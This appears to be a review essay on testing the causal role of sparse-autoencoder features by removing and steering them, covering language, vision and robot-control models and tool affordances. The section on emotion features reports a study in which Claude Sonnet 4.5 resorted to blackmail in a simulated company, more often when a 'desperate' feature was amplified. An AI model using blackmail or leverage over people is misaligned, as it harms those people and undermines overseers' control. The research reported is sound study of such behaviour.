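A network can represent a property without using it. The kitchenware network, for example, represents how people move a tool, but its recommendations don't depend on that. A language model might have a feature that responds to corkscrews, screwdrivers and jar lids without affecting anything the model writes about them. Probes and overlap counts only measure activations, so finding a feature's role in the network requires changing the feature while the model runs.

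### Removing a feature

The model processes a sentence up to a certain layer, where the SAE's encoder turns the activation $\mathbf{x}$ into feature values $\mathbf{z}$. The researcher sets the value of feature $j$ to zero, the decoder builds a new activation from the remaining features, and the model continues from there. This changes the decoder's output from $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ to $\hat{\mathbf{x}} - z_j\mathbf{b}_j$, where $\mathbf{b}_j$ is the feature's decoder direction.

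Comparing the result with the untouched model would be misleading. An SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, so sending the activation through it alters the output even when every feature stays on. Suppose that the word "twist" has a logit (the score that the model converts into a probability) of 6.0 in the untouched model, 5.2 with the full reconstruction, and 5.0 without the twisting feature. The feature accounts for a drop of only 0.2, and reconstruction error accounts for the other 0.8. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, therefore use the SAE's own reconstruction as the baseline:

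$$\Delta_j = \phi(\hat{\mathbf{x}} - z_j\mathbf{b}_j) - \phi(\hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

where $\phi$ is the rest of the model, from that layer to the logits.

Another solution is to keep the error. If $\mathbf{z}'$ contains the edited feature values, the model continues from

$$\mathbf{x} + B(\mathbf{z}' - \mathbf{z})$$

so whatever the SAE failed to capture stays in place. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) does this with models that control robots, and Hoang and colleagues do it when they remove several features at once. Both methods subtract the same $z_j\mathbf{b}_j$, but from different starting points, so later layers may respond differently.

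Removing any active feature can lower performance, so these experiments need a control. In one task, Hoang and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that assigned arbitrary labels to sets of words, and kept only the examples it answered correctly. Removing nine features that were active throughout the task lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar frequency and strength lowered it only to 93.6% on average.

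If removing a feature doesn't change the model's behavior, the model may still use the information that feature carries. For example, if ten near-duplicate features all respond to twisting, removing any one of them probably has little effect. Researchers would have to remove the whole group to test whether the model uses that information.

### Amplifying a feature

Steering follows the same route through the SAE but raises a feature's value. One can clamp the feature, which means fixing it at a chosen value, or add to its current value. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, add a multiple $s$ of the strongest feature's value:

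$$z_i' = z_i + s \cdot z_{\max}$$

A third option is to multiply the feature's current value, but *Not All Features Are Created Equal* points out that this can't turn on a feature that is off. To make a model treat a bottle opener as something people twist, one would have to add to the feature's value or clamp it.

The effect of amplifying a feature depends heavily on the strength used. Arad and colleagues steered a feature for hair while a model continued the text "She saw". At low strength nothing changed, at moderate strength the model wrote about a girl with messy hair, and at high strength it repeated "hair". Strong steering can take the activation far outside the range the model encountered in training, so the resulting behaviour may reveal little about what the feature normally does. Removing a feature gives better evidence of whether the model relies on it in ordinary use, while steering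 can show that the feature is enough to produce some behaviour.

### Features that track input and features that shape output

The inputs that activate a feature are a poor guide to its effect. Arad and colleagues showed this using two scores for features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They projected each feature's decoder direction onto the model's vocabulary to find the 20 tokens that the direction would promote most if it reached the output unchanged. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on this list.

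For the output score, they amplified the feature after the words "In my experience," and calculated the increase in

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked word from the list, $r$ is its rank, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. For a word near the top of the ranking, the bracket is almost 1, so the score is roughly the rise in that word's probability.

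Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third this pattern reversed. One early feature fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The hair feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

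A feature that people label "things one twists" because of its top inputs could easily be of the first kind. If steering it failed, that would show only that this feature doesn't directly promote the expected words. The model could still have a usable representation of twisting. Features between the early and late layers scored low on both measures, but some may work by changing later features, an effect that neither measure would capture.

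Arad and colleagues report that dropping features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, compared with the scores published by the benchmark's creators. When they reran the test without dropping any features, they got higher scores than the published ones. Compared with this rerun, dropping features produced a smaller gain, raising the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking only the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy, since similar features can steer about as well.

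### One feature, many effects

Even a feature that clearly matters may not have the same effect each time. Hoang and colleagues examined this in Gemma 2 2B with three types of SAE (ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka Batch TopK), each with about 65,000 features. They distinguish features tied to stable facts, such as which country a city is in, from features tied to operations, such as copying the word that followed an earlier pattern.

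Four of their five tasks involved operations: copying, using the arbitrary labels, completing rules about invented categories, and translating words. Translation also depends on stored vocabulary, so they treated it as a mixed case. For these four tasks, they selected features that were active in at least 90% of the examples. For the fifth task, which was about cities and countries, they searched for the smallest set of features that would make the model place Paris in Japan when transferred from "Tokyo" to "Paris".

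They then removed each feature in up to 64 contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. If $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the change in context $i$, scaled to length 1, the average cosine over all pairs of $n$ contexts is

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} \mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_k$$

A value near 1 means removing the feature shifts the output in the same direction every time. When the direction varied, they checked for other patterns, including whether the changes stayed within a few directions.

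| Type of feature | SAE | Features analysed | One consistent direction | A few directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 |
| Facts | TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 |
| Facts | Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 |
| Operations | ReLU | 135 | 0 | 1 |
| Operations | TopK | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Operations | Matryoshka | 54 | 2 | 1 |

A single consistent direction was rare for both facts and operations. They differ in the last column, where the share is 14% to 36% for facts and about 1% to 2% for operations. Most of the remaining features had diffuse effects or fitted none of the patterns.

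The figures for facts may understate how consistent factual features are. A method that looks for the smallest sufficient set kept 12,900 features of the ReLU SAE, about a fifth of the total, before Hoang and colleagues excluded those with too few examples. Many of these features may have little to do with countries. All the results are also limited to one layer of one fairly small model.

A feature can have consistent content even if removing it affects different words in different contexts. Suppose that removing a twisting feature mainly lowers "turn" in an instruction, "wrist" in a sentence about an injury, and "screw" in a description of a lid. The average cosine could be close to zero although every effect concerns twisting. A model might also have a feature for looking up a tool's movement, so that removing it lowers "twist" after "corkscrew" and "lever" after "bottle opener". That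 feature would be about handling in general rather than a particular movement. Experiments on tools should therefore measure whether the answers change in meaning, as well as which words become more likely.

### Steering towards the senses

Chlapanis and colleagues steered Gemma 3 4B and measured the content of its output. They took the features that best tracked human ratings of five kinds of property, clamped each one to a high value, and had the model again list four properties for each of the 293 abstract nouns.

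| Steered feature | Category counted | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory | Sensorimotor | 5.3% |
| Motor | Sensorimotor | 4.7% |
| Internal states | Internal states and emotions | 9.4% |
| Social | Social situations | 14.7% |
| Magnitude | Verbal associations | 1.7% |

These increases are probably in percentage points, because the outcome is a share of the model's answers. In that case, steering the sensory feature produced one more sensorimotor property for about every five nouns. If the increases are relative, the effects are much smaller. For example, a category that made up 30% of the answers would rise to only 31.6%, rather than 35.3%.

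The effect sizes aren't comparable across features. Chlapanis and colleagues generally set a feature to twice its typical value for the noun that activated it most, but they used the typical value for the internal-state feature because the model stopped following instructions properly at double strength. The sensory and motor features also share an outcome category, so the table would look the same if the motor feature had made the model list colours and smells.

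Chlapanis and colleagues call the experiment "merely" a "methodological sanity check". Forcing a feature to a high value overrides the model's normal use of it, so the experiment doesn't make the model choose properties more like people do. The result does support the link between the features and the categories, though a feature for food could also raise the sensorimotor count. Comparing these features with unrelated ones at similar strength would show how much of the shift comes from their content.

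### Whether a network role can be enough

Emotion features have much larger effects on what a model does, even though the model has no body. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic identified 171 representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), which Goldenberg and Gross discuss in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026). In a simulated company, the model resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Amplifying "desperate" and suppressing "calm" increased this to 72%, and steering the opposite way reduced it to zero. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions", where "functional" refers to a role in the network, and they don't claim that the model feels anything.

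Experiments on a smaller model support the same conclusion. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.2 3B respond to the same everyday events in six emotions. For each event, they subtracted the average of the six activations from each one to remove what the responses had in common. They then averaged the results for each emotion across events to get a direction for that emotion. When they added a direction while the model processed new events, with no instruction about emotion, 91% of responses expressed the intended emotion.

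Wang and colleagues found evidence that emotion directions in language models are stable and affect the output. They conclude that emotions in these models are more than surface reflections of the training data. But a model could learn such directions from text alone, so the experiment doesn't show that their content has any other source.

There is a reasonable case that a feature's functional role is enough to ground it. If Piantadosi and Hill are right that a concept's meaning lies mainly in how it relates to other concepts, then steering reveals some of those relations. Amplifying the "desperate" feature makes a model take more drastic action, much as a desperate person might. Goldenberg and Gross also don't think that lacking a body rules out emotion. Their example is a threatened group, which has no single body but can have a collective fear that narrows its attention and speeds up its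 decisions.

But they argue that Claude's features don't function as emotions do. Fear changes how a person processes everything else, whereas each pass through the network has a fixed structure, and in their view an emotion feature affects the output only as any other piece of context does. This conclusion seems premature, because in a transformer, the type of network these models use, the weight that a layer gives to each earlier word depends on the activations. A feature could therefore shift that weight from some words to others even though the structure is fixed. Researchers could measure whether emotion features do this, and for how long.

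Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that steering is strong evidence that the model uses these representations, but argues that we would expect them to influence the output in this way even if the model had only learned how people write about emotions. Human writing already contains the relations among fear, anger and shame, and using them helps a model predict text.

Zare argues that the missing element is "regulatory embodiment", meaning internal variables that affect whether the system can keep operating, such as the charge of a battery. In Zare's view, a written description of the battery does not play the same causal role, because a model can ignore or contradict the description, while a robot cannot run on an empty battery. A text-based system would also have regulatory embodiment if some variable constrained it in the same way.

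This requirement makes more sense for emotions than for tools. It concerns what makes a fear the system's own, but knowing how people move a corkscrew doesn't require having anything at stake. Evidence from people born without hands suggests that this knowledge doesn't require moving one by hand either. Sofroniew's features also change how the model itself behaves, whereas a twisting feature in a chatbot mostly changes how it describes other people's behaviour, so we can't assume that the emotion results apply to tools.

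On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a feature probably needs a role in the network to refer to something, but that role isn't enough. Training can favour a feature for carrying information about twisting only if the feature affects the output. If removing the feature and any duplicates never changed an answer, it would be hard to argue that training had selected it for carrying that information, unless it had affected answers earlier in training.

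### Changing the handling and nothing else

To show that a model uses a representation of manipulation, an intervention would have to change the model's answers about how objects are handled, but not its answers about purpose, appearance or topic. *RAVEL* (2024) runs a similar test on other subjects, checking whether a method can find a feature that encodes one attribute of a thing separately from the rest. *SAEBench* (2025) applies this test to SAEs by copying selected feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

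For tools, the choice of pair matters. Transferring the movement of a bottle opener to a corkscrew would be a poor test because both open bottles, so the answers about purpose would stay the same even if the transfer had carried over every property. A crowbar differs from a corkscrew in all four respects, so any side effects would be visible.

| Question about the corkscrew | Normal answer | Only handling transferred | Everything transferred |
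|---|---|---|---|
| How does one move it? | Twist | Lever | Lever |
| What is it for? | Opening wine | Opening wine | Prying things apart |
| What does it look like? | A spiral with a handle | A spiral with a handle | A long metal bar |
| Where does one find it? | Kitchen | Kitchen | Workshop |

*SAEBench* averages two scores, one for changing the target attribute and one for preserving the others. Transferring everything and transferring nothing would both average 0.5, so researchers should report the two scores separately. *MIB* (2025) also tests both change and preservation, by using prompts of which only half are about the changed attribute, and finds that swapping the whole activation fails.

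Questions about handling also have to test more than the verb, because otherwise a feature that only promotes the word "lever" would pass. *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) uses problems in which the right object has no association with the usual tool, so a model has to work out which properties matter. A similar question here would be whether someone who can't rotate their forearm could use the corkscrew. After a successful transfer, the answer should change from no to yes. Transferring the same features should also work for tools that weren't used to select them, but transferring random features with similar activity should not.

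A matching test would try to change the model's answers about a tool's purpose without changing its answers about how to handle the tool. Without this test, a change in only the handling answers might just mean that they are easier to disrupt because the model has less information about handling. If both tests succeeded, the result would resemble the contrast between patients who lose knowledge of how to move tools and patients who lose knowledge of what tools are for.

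Research on such patients also suggests that removing a feature may not show where knowledge is stored. Damage to the left inferior parietal lobule often causes apraxia, and for decades most researchers concluded that this region stores knowledge of manipulation. *Structural Disconnection of the Tool Use Network after Left Hemisphere Stroke* argues that the region is more like a hub that combines information from other regions, and that damage to the connections can also cause apraxia. Similarly, if removing a feature ruins every answer about twisting, that feature might only pass on what earlier layers have computed. In a network, unlike in a patient, researchers can put the feature back and repeat the removal one layer earlier.

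## Training on images, action labels and robot movement

Removing a feature shows what it does in a trained network, but not which part of the training produced it. If features for handling depend on experience, changing the training data should change them. They should be weak in a network that learned about tools only from text, perhaps stronger in one that also learned from pictures or action labels, and strongest in one that learned from robot movement. Testing this requires networks that differ only in their training data, which are rare. For example, the comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 couldn't isolate the effect of images on ratings.

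### What networks learn from photographs

*Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions in vision networks and found some that recur across architectures and training tasks. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* compared 162 models and also found shared dimensions in how they represent objects. These dimensions capture high-level conceptual properties, and models with more of them predicted activity in the inferotemporal cortex of macaques more accurately. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for the dimensions behind the agreement between networks and people.

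A dimension that appears regardless of the training task probably doesn't depend on experience of action. It could still separate graspable objects from other objects, because things that fit in a hand tend to look alike. A test of whether the dimension reflects more than appearance has to keep shape constant.

Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, used pictures of faces, bodies, hands and three kinds of object: tools, things people grasp but don't use to act on other things (such as bottles), and things too large to grasp (such as vehicles). All three kinds of object had similar overall shapes. In the left lateral occipitotemporal cortex, at the side of the visual brain, the area that responded most to hands and the area that responded most to tools shared 45% of the smaller area. The hand area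 did not overlap with the area for the other graspable objects.

Cortinovis and colleagues then gave the pictures to three kinds of network, two trained to recognise objects and one trained to recognise actions. In all three, similarity between activations mainly reflected whether the pictures showed body parts or objects, then their shape, and did not significantly reflect action in any layer. The researchers measured overlap between units in only one kind of network, and there the overlap between hands and tools was no greater than between hands and other graspable objects (0.59 for both, on a scale where 0.5 means no relationship).

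So training on actions wasn't enough to produce the grouping of hands and tools found in the brain. A network can often recognise an action from its setting, since a clip of someone in a pool probably shows swimming, so it may never need to represent what a hand does. Cortinovis and colleagues suggest that the brain may group hands and tools because people often see them together, or because people learn the connection by using tools. Clips of actions presumably show hands with tools too, so the third network's result is weak evidence that seeing them together is not enough.

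The result seems to conflict with Walbrin and colleagues' finding that CLIP generally predicts human dimensions of manipulation well. But CLIP learned from captions as well as images, and their predictions could succeed even if manipulation did not dominate its activations. Cortinovis and colleagues mostly compared overall similarities, which can miss a property confined to a small subspace of the activations.

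### Choosing a paintbrush to sweep up coffee

Researchers can also train a network to describe tools by chosen properties. In *Flexible Tool Selection through Low-dimensional Attribute Alignment of Vision and Language*, Hao, Wen and colleagues (2025) had 30 people rate 115 tools on 13 attributes, such as hardness, size and how much the hand is involved. They trained a vision network to predict the ratings from photographs, and a language model to predict from a task description which attributes the right tool should have. The system then picks the tool whose attributes match best. For example, it should pick a paintbrush for cleaning up coffee grounds when there is no broom.

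This system chose the right tool out of ten 74% of the time, compared with 20% for matching the task directly to tool names and 73% for GPT-4o. Accuracy fell most when graspability, hand involvement or elongation was left out. Hao and colleagues call these three "manipulation-related", but their own list classes elongation as a physical property, and none of the 13 attributes describes what a tool is for. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether handling matters more than purpose.

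Gemini generated the training task descriptions from each tool's attribute ratings, so the wording may reveal the attributes that the language model has to predict. Hao and colleagues also chose the attributes, so the system's success shows that these properties are useful for selecting tools, but not that a network would learn them without being given them.

### Where one can walk, swim or climb

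The most thorough comparison of affordances in people and vision networks concerns places. It started from a result in *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes* (Bonner and Epstein, 2018). People in a scanner looked at 50 pictures of indoor spaces and pressed a button whenever they saw a bathroom. Other people drew the paths they would take through each room. Rooms with similar paths produced similar activity in the occipital place area, a region near the back of the brain that responds to scenes.

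A network trained only to name types of scene, such as kitchens, also represented the paths people could walk through them. The paths explained some of the variation in the occipital place area's activity, and the network accounted for more than half of that portion. It relied on fine detail, horizontal and vertical edges, and the lower part of the picture, and visualisations suggested that it also used large surfaces and the junctions between them. A network can therefore learn something about where people can walk without moving, because the floor plan is visible in the pictures.

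Some affordances are harder to infer from a scene's layout. *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features* (Groen, Greene and colleagues, 2018) tested a much wider range of actions. According to *Humans and CNNs see differently* (Bartnik and Groen, 2023), that study found that affordances were strongly reflected in people's judgements but not in scene-selective brain areas or in convolutional networks, the type of vision network that Bonner and Epstein used.

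Bartnik and Groen tried to explain the disagreement using 231 new photographs, split equally between indoor, natural and built outdoor scenes. For each photograph, about 22 people marked which of six actions were possible: walking, cycling, driving, swimming, boating and climbing. Each scene therefore has six scores, as in these invented examples.

| | Walk | Cycle | Drive | Swim | Boat | Climb |
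|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Indoor pool | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Footpath | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The distance between two scenes is 1 minus the correlation between their rows. The lake is 0.27 from the pool and 1.48 from the footpath, even though a lakeside footpath might share the lake's trees, sky and water.

Distances based on actions turned out to be fairly independent of other properties. They correlated at only 0.3 on average with distances based on objects, materials, scene category and global properties, which correlated at 0.61 with each other. A later abstract from the project, *Unveiling task-dependent action affordance representations* (2024), reports that all the other properties combined explained about 20% of the variation in the action scores. (Some of the remaining 80% is presumably disagreement between the people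 who did the marking.)

*Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior* (Bartnik and colleagues, 2025) reported the main results. Scene-selective brain areas represented possible actions independently of objects, materials, scene category and global properties, whatever task people did in the scanner. The tasks listed in the 2024 abstract were naming actions, naming objects and attending to a central point. That abstract called the representations task-dependent because they matched people's judgements more closely during the two naming tasks. Both descriptions could be true if the task affects how strong the representation is but not whether it is present.

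Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes, or to perform other visual tasks, matched these representations less well than they matched representations of objects. Training networks directly on the action labels improved the match with people's judgements, as did using language embeddings (vectors learned from text) centred on affordances. None of the models fully captured how people perceive the possible actions. In a preprint from the same project, *Distinct representation of navigational action affordances in human behavior*, a multimodal model that combined visual features with language matched people best.

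In the University of Amsterdam's *What the human brain can do that AI can't* (2025), project leader Iris Groen says that training on actions let models somewhat approximate people's answers, but that their internal calculations still didn't match the brain patterns. A follow-up, *Temporal misalignment in scene perception* (2025), measured electrical activity in the brain and found signals of possible actions within 200 milliseconds. The networks it tested mostly matched earlier brain responses to simple features of the image.

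Groen connects the gap to the fact that people link what they see to their experience of the physical world, whereas AI models exist only in a computer. This is possible, but the experiments don't test it, because none of the networks had experience of moving. People can also tell that a lake is suitable for a boat without ever having steered one. Another possible reason for the gap is that 231 labelled photographs are too few to learn from. The improvement from language suggests that text contains part of what the visual networks lacked.

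The improvement from action labels is similar to the effect of fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on sensorimotor ratings. In both cases the network learned people's answers. The resulting features may carry information about action, but they came from pictures and labels, not from movement.

### Riding horses and stroking them

Object labels can be more specific about purpose and handling. *Learning Intermediate Features of Object Affordances with a Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) trained a network to recognise affordances in images in the hope of finding the dimensions underlying them. *Grounding human-object interaction to affordance behavior in multimodal datasets* separated telic affordances, which are an object's conventional uses, from Gibsonian affordances, which are other ways of interacting with it, such as holding it.

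The trained network placed bicycles near horses when people were riding them. When people interacted with horses in other ways, it placed the horses closer to dogs. It grouped objects that people hold, such as apples, bottles and knives, with pictures of driving in which the hands on the steering wheel were clearly visible. Pictures of driving that showed the whole car ended up elsewhere.

This is close to the contrast between a corkscrew's purpose and its movement, since the same animal has different neighbours depending on what someone is doing with it. But the network received pictures of the interactions, so the grouping could reflect visual similarity. A person on a horse looks like a person on a bicycle, and a hand on a wheel looks like a hand on a bottle. The evidence is also a two-dimensional plot, which can distort distances. Showing that the network represents use would require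 finding the same grouping in pictures of the horse and the bicycle with nobody on them.

### How a robot model produces movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction into movements of a robot. Suppose the instruction is "open the wine". The model splits the images and the words into tokens, adds the state of the robot (such as the angles of its joints), and processes them together in a transformer. This transformer usually comes from a vision-language model that has already learned from pictures and text. A final component, sometimes a separate network called an action expert, then produces a chunk of actions for the next moments,

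$$C_t = (\mathbf{a}_t, \mathbf{a}_{t+1}, \dots, \mathbf{a}_{t+H-1})$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. In a common arrangement, each $\mathbf{a}$ has seven numbers: three for moving the gripper, three for rotating it and one for opening or closing it. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, takes new images and repeats the process.

Many of these models learn from demonstrations, recordings in which a person guides the robot through a task. In the simplest version, training reduces the difference between the predicted actions $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ and the recorded ones:

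$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \|\hat{\mathbf{a}}_{t+i} - \mathbf{a}_{t+i}\|^2$$

Training a robot model to predict movements encourages it to represent manipulation in a way that training a chatbot does not. Using a corkscrew or a screwdriver requires large values for the same rotation, while levering off a cap requires a different rotation. Confusing these movements increases the loss. The tools' purposes are not part of the loss, although instructions often state them.

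### Steering a robot's reach

The internal features of these models affect movement, but the effects vary. Häon and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, projected activations onto the model's vocabulary and found activation directions that correspond to words for speed and direction of movement. Changing these activation directions changed which action the model chose, without further training. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes the control as limited and says that interventions in earlier work on robot models often had weak, inconsistent or unintended effects.

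One likely reason is that some researchers averaged the activations over all tokens, which shrinks a signal present at only one of 300 tokens to 1/300 of its strength. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* compared five robot models. According to the summary of its results in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), averaging destroyed information needed for action even when the SAE reconstructed the activations well.

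*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* kept the tokens separate and trained on about 52 million activations from 45,344 episodes. It also tried to solve the problem that an SAE can split one continuous property, such as the position of the gripper, into many features. A block-sparse featurizer gives each feature several numbers instead of one:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_g B_g\,\mathbf{z}_g$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_g$ is a short list of numbers, for example three, and $B_g$ contains the same number of directions. Training switches whole blocks on or off. The length of $\mathbf{z}_g$ measures how strongly the feature is present, and its direction gives the value of the property. If a robot model had a block for turning, a door key and a corkscrew could both activate it, but with different values of $\mathbf{z}_g$.

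The blocks tracked the gripper's position, how far it was open, what the camera showed and how far the task had progressed. To test whether they affected the model's predicted movements, the researchers placed two objects at opposite ends of a table and told the model to pick up one of them. They then looked for the smallest set of features that would redirect the predicted reach to the other object, and tried the same set on new scenes. The percentages are relative to the effect of replacing the whole activation.

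| Where the edit took place | Blocks edited | Effect | SAE features edited | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word for the object | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| The camera image | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| The token from which the model reads the action | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

Both methods worked on new scenes, so these features are not tied to the recordings used to find them. The advantage of blocks is smaller than it looks, because each block has three numbers. Editing 20.4 blocks changes about 61 numbers and has less effect than editing the 36 numbers in the SAE's set.

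All three edits change which object the robot reaches for or where it reaches. They don't change what the robot does with the object after grasping it. An equivalent test for manipulation would keep the gripper on the same bottle and change a twisting motion into a levering one, preferably using features found on other tools.

### Telling a movement from a memory

A feature that seems to represent a movement may be specific to a few recordings. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) sorts SAE features into three classes. Memorised features respond to particular episodes, objects or fragments of a movement. The other two classes work across many episodes. Reactive features respond to the present situation, such as a grasp or a lift, and predictive features contain evidence about what will happen next.

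Mai and colleagues describe each feature with seven numbers, including the share of episodes in which it is active, how often it switches on and how well it predicts later actions. They labelled a sample of features by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest.

The share of episodes in which a feature is active is a useful clue, but it depends on the data. Suppose 10 of 1,000 episodes involve twisting. A feature that responds to every twist, whatever the object, is active in 1% of episodes. So is a feature that responds to a distinctive kitchen that appears in 10 episodes. Adding episodes of people twisting new objects in other rooms could distinguish the two, since only the first feature should respond.

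Predictive features are difficult to identify for a different reason. One of the seven measures takes the direction $\mathbf{d}$ of an active feature and finds its highest cosine with the model's activations $\mathbf{y}$ at later moments. A feature for a red tablecloth would do well on this measure in an episode where the tablecloth stays in view, even though it predicts no change. A stricter version would subtract the present similarity,

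$$\max_{\delta} \cos(\mathbf{d}, \mathbf{y}_{t+\delta}) - \cos(\mathbf{d}, \mathbf{y}_t)$$

so that a feature scores only if the future resembles it more than the present does. The classifier uses the other six measures too, which should catch some of these cases.

Mai and colleagues applied the method to three ordinary VLAs and four world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. Predictive structure was clearest in LingBot-VA, which first predicts what the cameras will show and then computes the actions. Two of the other world-action models predict the future only during training, and their features were more like those of an ordinary VLA. This suggests that a network's features depend on what it has to predict as well as on the recordings it learns from. But LingBot-VA was the only model of its type, and it was tested on only a subset of the tasks in one of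 the two benchmarks.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* provides more direct evidence that particular recordings matter. It found a feature for recovering from a failure and traced it to its sources in DROID, a collection of robot demonstrations. Masking fewer than 1.4% of the tokens during fine-tuning removed the behaviour. A similar experiment for tools would be to mask every demonstration of twisting and then check whether the corkscrew and the screwdriver still share a feature.

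### Learning from someone else's movements

A robot model's feature for gripper position carries information about a bodily property, and steering shows that such features can guide action. It is harder to establish where the feature came from, because the transformer had usually learned about objects such as corkscrews from text and photographs before it received any sensory and motor signals from the robot's camera images and recorded movements.

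The recordings also show movements that somebody else chose. During this kind of training, the model's predictions don't move anything, as with the imagined network that learns from a sensorigraph. According to *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026), an animal's estimate of the available actions becomes more precise as it moves, explores and gets feedback, and its actions create new possibilities and remove others. Recordings lack this feedback because they show the results of the demonstrator's movements, but not of the model's mistakes.

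This difference doesn't rule out grounding, since people also learn about unfamiliar tools by watching others handle them. Unlike the sensorigraph network, a robot model moves a robot when in use, even if its weights no longer change.

On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, what training counts as success matters more than whether the system has a body. Copying a recording is a weak standard, because if the demonstrator misses the cork and the recording stays in the data, the robot is trained to miss it too. Keeping only successful demonstrations would help, because whether a demonstration succeeds depends on the cork. Further training that rewards the robot for getting the cork out would also help. In both cases, training would favour features partly because they carry correct information about corkscrews, which is what the account requires.

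Robot models also make it possible to test Barsalou's view. If he is right, removing features for twisting should impair both the movement and the concept. Editing features on the word for an object already redirects the robot's reach, so the word and the movement are connected, but Mahon and Caramazza would also expect this connection. Deciding between the views would require removing features for twisting from the part of the model that produces actions and checking whether the model could still answer questions about corkscrews.

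A positive result would show that the model's features reflect how the robot handles objects. A two-fingered gripper can't hold a corkscrew as a person does, and it may have to turn its whole wrist where people use their fingertips. A model trained on its movements might group tools by handle width instead of by human grip. Affordances depend on the agent, so this grouping could be grounded in action and still match no human ratings.

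### The same concepts before and after

The most informative study would train a copy of a vision-language model to control a robot, then compare how the original and the copy represent the same tools. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

*Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (2026) is perhaps the closest study, although it concerns video games. It used features from a vision-language model and from an action model to predict which of six actions 32 players mainly took in each level. The vision-language model's features scored 0.342 and the action model's scored 0.362, compared with 0.167 for guessing. The paper treats this difference as too small to show a reliable advantage from training on actions. Even a large difference would have been hard to interpret unless the two models were otherwise alike.

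A before-and-after comparison of tools would need a control for the same reason. Any further training changes a network, and robot recordings contain new pictures of kitchens and workshops as well as movements. Researchers could therefore train a second copy on the same recordings with written captions in place of the actions. If $\Delta_M$ is the extra overlap between tools that people move alike, as in the matched sets described earlier, the effect of the movements is

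$$(\Delta_M^{\text{robot}} - \Delta_M^{\text{before}}) - (\Delta_M^{\text{captions}} - \Delta_M^{\text{before}}) = \Delta_M^{\text{robot}} - \Delta_M^{\text{captions}}$$

The more important comparison is between the copy trained on robot movement and the copy trained on captions, because the original model they share cancels out. Comparing them with the original is still useful for showing whether robot training strengthened the grouping or only preserved it while captions weakened it. The captions would have to avoid verbs like "twist", or they would teach the second copy about handling too.

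A single SAE should also be trained on activations from all three versions. With separate SAEs, a new feature for twisting might come from a different random seed rather than from training on robot movement.
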